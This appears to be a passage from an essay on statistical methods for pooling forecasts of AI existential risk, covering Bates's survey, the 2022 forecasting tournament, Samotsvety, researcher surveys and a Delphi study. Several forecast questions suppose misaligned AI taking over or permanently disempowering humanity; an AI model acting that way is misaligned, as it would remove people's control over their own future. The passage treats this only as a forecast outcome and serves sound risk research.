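Many AI risk estimates multiply the probabilities of separate steps, as Ord's does (50% × 20%). When several people have estimated each step, one can pool the answers to each step and then multiply, or multiply each person's answers and then pool the products. The two methods can give different results for medians, as Beard and colleagues warned, and for the other two rules. The size of the difference depends on which answers come from the same person.

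Suppose three people estimate the chance that AI surpasses humans this century, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Their answers to the first question are 20%, 50% and 90%. If their answers to the second are 5%, 20% and 80%, respectively, multiplying each person's two answers puts the chance that both happen at 1%, 10% and 72%. If the same three people instead answer 20%, 80% and 5% to the second question, the results are 4%, 40% and 4.5%.

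| Rule | Pool, then multiply | Multiply, then pool: same people low on both | Multiply, then pool: mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.7% | 27.7% | 16.2% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.5% | 12.5% | 9.9% |

Pooling each step first gives the same result in both versions because it ignores which answers came from the same person. If people's answers to one step depend on their answers to another, multiplying each person's answers together before pooling is safer. A geometric mean of plain probabilities would give 9.0% in every column, but the pooled probabilities of the event happening and not happening would not add up to 100%.

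### Bates's "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, took this much further in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay adapts a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to estimate the risk from an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, assuming someone builds one. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums and a blog where people often discuss AI risk, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The averages below are geometric means of odds, and each step assumes the ones above it.

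| Step | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
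| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer to a direct question about the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates went beyond the 18.7% figure and made 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six steps, regardless of who had given the other answers, and multiplied them. The forecasts had a geometric mean of odds of about 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of about 9.7%. Just over half were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more.

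So many of the products are low because one low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not change that. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

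#### The wrong average

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no aliens. Bates's essay explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average number of civilisations is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none, so the average is a poor guide to that chance.

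As a commenter pointed out, this does not carry over to an average of probabilities. If a fair coin toss decides whether humanity faces a 3% or a 33% risk, the risk before anyone sees the result is 18%, the arithmetic mean. If the synthetic forecasts represent worlds we might live in, Bates's own results rule out an overall risk of 1.6%, because a 5% chance of a world with at least a 50% risk contributes at least 2.5 percentage points.

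The difference could change a decision. Another commenter imagined a bet that pays $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which correctly gives an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which implies an expected loss of about $11.

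In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman said the headline figure should have been 9.7%. Sevilla disagreed and defended the geometric mean of odds, citing its record on real forecasts. Bates only weakly preferred it and thought the distribution mattered more than any average. For example, a homeowner whose house has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year should find out which, rather than plan for something in between.

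#### Independence between the steps

Sevilla's main objection was that Bates had treated people's answers to different steps as independent. Another commenter gave the example of Aida, who assigns 10% to each of six steps, and Bjorn, who assigns 99% to each. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If their answers are mixed at random, only one synthetic forecast in 64 consists entirely of Bjorn's answers, and the arithmetic mean drops to 2.6%. But if Aida is wrong about the first step, that is a reason to trust her less on the other five.

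The essay calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Bates replied to the objection with a table of correlations between the survey answers. There were more correlations than chance would produce, but they mostly involved the step about the difficulty of building safe AGI. Merging the steps into four had also made little difference to the geometric mean of odds. Bates thought the independence assumption was reasonable but agreed that it was the most likely place for a critical flaw.

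The low answers were not spread randomly among people. Five people gave one answer below 10%, two people gave two such answers, two gave three, and one gave four. If the answers were independent, Bates would have expected only about one person to give two.

A more direct test is to multiply each respondent's own six answers. Bates did this after another commenter suggested it, and the table compares the results with those from the synthetic forecasts. The comparison is not exact because some respondents skipped questions.

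| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Bates took this to mean that correlation might lower the result by about half, which did not seem to invalidate it given uncertainty of a factor of ten or more. The table also shows that the choice of average matters much more than the mixing. Changing the average multiplies the result by six or more, while keeping each person's answers together less than doubles it. Sevilla's preferred method gives 2.3%, and accepting both objections gives 17.3%, close to the original 18.7%. Most of the "dissolving" therefore comes from applying the geometric mean of odds to the products instead of to each step.

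The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. A low product also doesn't necessarily reflect any knowledge about AI, since six answers of 50% from people who know nothing about it would also multiply to about 1.6%.

Bates's claim about low-risk worlds has a further difficulty, because the survey asked each respondent for a single probability. Suppose one respondent thinks human survival depends on something like a fair coin toss. Another thinks AGI is equally likely to be very easy or very hard to make safe, with a 99% chance of survival if it is easy and 1% if it is hard. Both would put the risk at 50%, although only the second believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds. The spread of the synthetic forecasts measures how much the 42 respondents disagreed, and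 it would be the same even if none of them believed in such worlds.

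## Differences in elicitation, shared sources and weights

Bates's 42 respondents answered the same questions, but figures from separate projects also differ because the organisers recruited different people, worded the question differently and showed participants different material first. These differences can change a result far more than the choice of average does.

### Three forecasts compared

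From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various hazards. Participants forecast alone, then in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, then in a mixed team, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which meant paying participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts.

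The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38%, and AI experts 3%, that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The 3% median comes from only about 30 people, because most of the 89 experts worked on other hazards.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong short-term records, gave a much higher figure the same year. Eleven members estimated the probability that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) takes over by 2100. They were asked to assume that no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The co-founder who compiled them dropped the highest and lowest, and pooling the other nine by the geometric mean of odds gave 25%.

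| Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over, if no catastrophe comes first | 25% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Human extinction from any cause | 0.3% |

Samotsvety's figure is 66 times the superforecasters', partly because Samotsvety estimated the risk of AI takeover and the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction. Several tournament teams argued that an AI would struggle to kill people on remote islands and in uncontacted tribes, or would have no reason to try. That is a reason to lower an estimate of extinction, but not of takeover.

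The two groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. Using similar definitions of AGI, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of it arriving by 2070, while Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of it arriving within 20 years. This disagreement explains only part of the gap between their risk estimates. Assuming AGI by 2070, Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, while the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%.

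The Forecasting Research Institute describes that 1% as more than four times the superforecasters' ordinary estimate for AI, but the increase may not show much about AGI. The follow-up question was about human extinction and did not name AI as the cause. The median answer was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the same medians for the tournament's question about extinction from all causes, so much of the apparent increase could come from the change of question.

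Metaculus users' answers to related questions are hard to reconcile. In 2025, their answers to a series of questions on global catastrophes implied a 12% chance of losing more than 95% of humanity by 2100. They put the chance of extinction at 0.3%, which means only about one such disaster in 40 would kill everyone. This is possible, but one active forecaster said that some users had joked about betting low on extinction because nobody would be left to score them.

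All these forecasts are now dated. The tournament's participants stopped updating theirs on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That matches Samotsvety's figure, but most of the respondents had chosen to work on the problem.

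### The wording of the question

Katja Grace has led four rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, the median answer was 5% for a question on how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10% for another question, on the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

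Different people answered the two questions, so the medians do not show that anyone contradicted themselves. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, the more specific question should have produced the lower figure. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The same survey had a larger inconsistency on dates. The median year for AI to match humans at all tasks was 2047, but the median for full automation of human labour was 2116.

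The Forecasting Research Institute found a much stronger effect when it surveyed the public about extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was roughly a million times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. The survey did not measure the effect in either group.

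Changing the outcome can reverse whether experts or superforecasters give the higher probability. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer expert panel, LEAP, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

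A published percentage sometimes measures something other than the probability of the event. An earlier LEAP report presented 23% as the chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the figure was the panel's prediction of the share of its own members who would say, in 2030, that this scenario most closely matched reality. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. Anyone who copied the 23% into a database before the correction would have recorded the wrong quantity.

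### Shared sources

Individual errors partly cancelled out on the tournament's short-run questions. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

Errors that are correlated cancel less. Suppose n estimates have errors with the same variance, σ², and the same correlation, ρ, between every pair. The variance of their arithmetic mean is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The mean of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m, so setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

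m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation | 10 estimates are worth | 100 estimates are worth | Limit as more are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ninety extra estimates add almost nothing. Nobody can measure this correlation for existential risk, because that requires knowing how wrong each estimate was, but it is often possible to see who influenced whom.

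Pooling the AI estimates from the tournament, Samotsvety and Bates's survey with Joe Carlsmith's own estimate would count his way of dividing up the problem several times. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had taken Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith as the most pessimistic respectable view. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's argument and filled in their own numbers. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had spent several meetings discussing it. Bates's survey used an adapted version of his argument.

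Estimates that use Carlsmith's steps all benefit if those steps are the right ones. But if he left out a route to catastrophe, most of the estimates will leave it out too, and their agreement will make the pooled figure look more certain than it is.

### Who answers

A bias that all the estimates share does not shrink as more estimates are added. Suppose half of all AI researchers would put the risk at 20% and half at 2%, so the average is 11%. If 30% of the more worried half answer a survey and only 10% of the others do, the average answer is 15.5%. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would narrow the margin of error but leave the average at 15.5%.

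The tournament showed some signs of this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long been concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the movement's connection to the 2023 researcher survey.

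Samotsvety calculated a separate figure of 14%, instead of 25%, for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. Five people are too few to show how much of the difference comes from the movement, especially if the compiler again dropped the highest and lowest answers.

It is also unclear which group a correction should favour. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly researchers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic AI risks, while respondents in industry averaged 3.57. The whole-sample average therefore depends on how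 many people from each group replied.

The least worried respondents in the survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to look for them. The first explanation would justify giving more weight to estimates from people who know the arguments, but the second would not, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

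### Choosing weights

Cooke's method cannot test experts on past extinctions. Beard and colleagues considered testing them on short-term AI forecasts instead, but saw no obvious way to tell how success at those relates to success at long-term forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172 in its tournament, that had known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so weighting people by accuracy would have little systematic effect on the pooled estimate.

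The choice of test questions matters, however. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. A test on AI alone would favour the experts and so raise the pooled risk.

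An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt supports the AI result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

This is good evidence against superforecasters' low estimates of AI progress, but weaker evidence against their low estimates of extinction risk, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think humans will remain in control. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Short-term results therefore do little to show whether they or less worried forecasters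 are right about the long run.

Reciprocal scores can be calculated before 2100, and weighting forecasts by them would lower the estimate. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. But superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known, so high scores may reflect familiarity with colleagues' views rather than accuracy about the risk.

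Beard and colleagues also had doubts about asking experts to rate each other, because such ratings often mean little, especially for existential risk. Another approach is to repeat the question much later and give more weight to people whose answers stay the same. This would penalise Christiano, who said his number would vary, and anyone who had changed their mind for a good reason.

People often weight sources by their own judgement of who is worth listening to. The compiler of Samotsvety's forecasts published a ranking that put individuals with good judgement who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk first, Samotsvety second and superforecasters third, but was unsure where to place thoughtful AI experts. The compiler gave little weight to large surveys of AI researchers or to Metaculus, and thought that probably fewer than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done as much work as reading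 Carlsmith's report. Readers can at least inspect the ranking, and the compiler admitted to a possible bias in favour of Samotsvety.

The choice of weights can matter less than the choice of which estimates to include. Giving the tournament's AI experts 80% of the weight and its superforecasters 20% gives an arithmetic mean of 2.5%, and reversing the weights gives 0.9%. Adding Samotsvety's 25% and weighting all three equally gives 9.5%, although this mean mixes estimates of takeover and extinction.

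Weighting estimates by type of method is no easier. Two papers on influenza research, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier, both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their results differ by a factor of over ten million. Fouchier argued that past figures needed adjusting because laboratories had become safer. A rule that gave both papers the same weight because they used the same model would ignore their disagreement about the inputs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is still no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice asks companies to use it.

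### Whether to combine estimates at all

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) compared seven methods and recommended combining them. They proposed showing a panel of experts the results of every method, then asking for an overall judgement. Unlike a formula, a panel can notice that two results share a flaw, or that one method has left something out.

Beard and colleagues objected that this would make quite different perspectives more alike, lose insights and introduce bias. They added that the extra work might discourage researchers from doing such studies at all. They preferred that researchers choose whichever method suited their purpose and accept the resulting variety.

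Karger and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts in the tournament did little to change each other's views, despite four months of discussion and money on offer for persuasion. That makes it less likely that a panel would simply converge. But participants suspected that the figures in the briefing had influenced people from the start. A panel could reduce this problem by writing down its own estimates before seeing anyone else's. Its final judgement would still depend on all the earlier results, so pooling it with them would count them twice.

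Aird's later slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, propose keeping all estimates visible in a public collection. An organiser would maintain it, accept suggestions from readers, and convert the entries to a few common quantities, such as the yearly probability of nuclear conflict, stating the assumptions used. Aird also suggests possibly adding weights and showing several averages and measures of spread. Readers could then see how much a result depends on the choices behind it.

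Aird also listed ways in which this might do harm:

- The inputs may be too noisy or biased for any summary to be useful.
- A database may give numerical estimates too much importance compared with other evidence.
- Readers may anchor on the results and repeat them.
- Estimates that are not independent may exaggerate agreement, and poor ones may exaggerate disagreement.
- The project may look naive or alarmist, or give the impression that nuclear war is unlikely.
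- Some of the information may be dangerous to spread.

According to the slides, the level of risk is also often not what people most need to know when making a decision. Showing several averages helps with the choice of pooling rule but does not reduce a bias that all the entries share.

In 2025 a forum user who usually adopts Metaculus forecasts with little hesitation reviewed the main aggregates of existential risk (the tournament, Metaculus, the 2008 Oxford survey and the 2023 survey of AI researchers) and found none reliable enough to adopt. The user put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50% and trusted that estimate more than any of the aggregates. The aggregates are inconsistent with one another, but the user dismissed the tournament partly because its figures were much lower than the user's own. A single person's estimate has no long-term track record either, and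 it isn't an average, so different people's errors can't offset each other.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

Structured elicitation has advanced since Beard and colleagues called for more of it in 2020. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. The study divided AI risk into 24 types, and the experts judged the severity of those within their expertise.

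The study fixed some of the problems with earlier figures by having every expert use the same five-year period, to late 2030, and the same severity scale. Experts also gave separate estimates for business as usual and for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, they estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, which fell to about 12% with the mitigation efforts. The study described those efforts only briefly, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

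"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues cite this difference as a reason the tournament's estimates for 2030, 0.01% to 0.35%, were so much lower. In their introduction, they also give the tournament's forecast of extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and they don't mention the superforecasters' 0.38%.

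The 24 percentages cannot be combined into one probability. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap and catastrophes are probably correlated, so the true figure could be far lower. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability and warn against inferring that it is high. They describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies.

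The scale's highest category, "catastrophic", includes both a $101 billion loss and the extinction of humanity. The experts gave no separate probability for extinction or permanent collapse, and none for any year after 2030.
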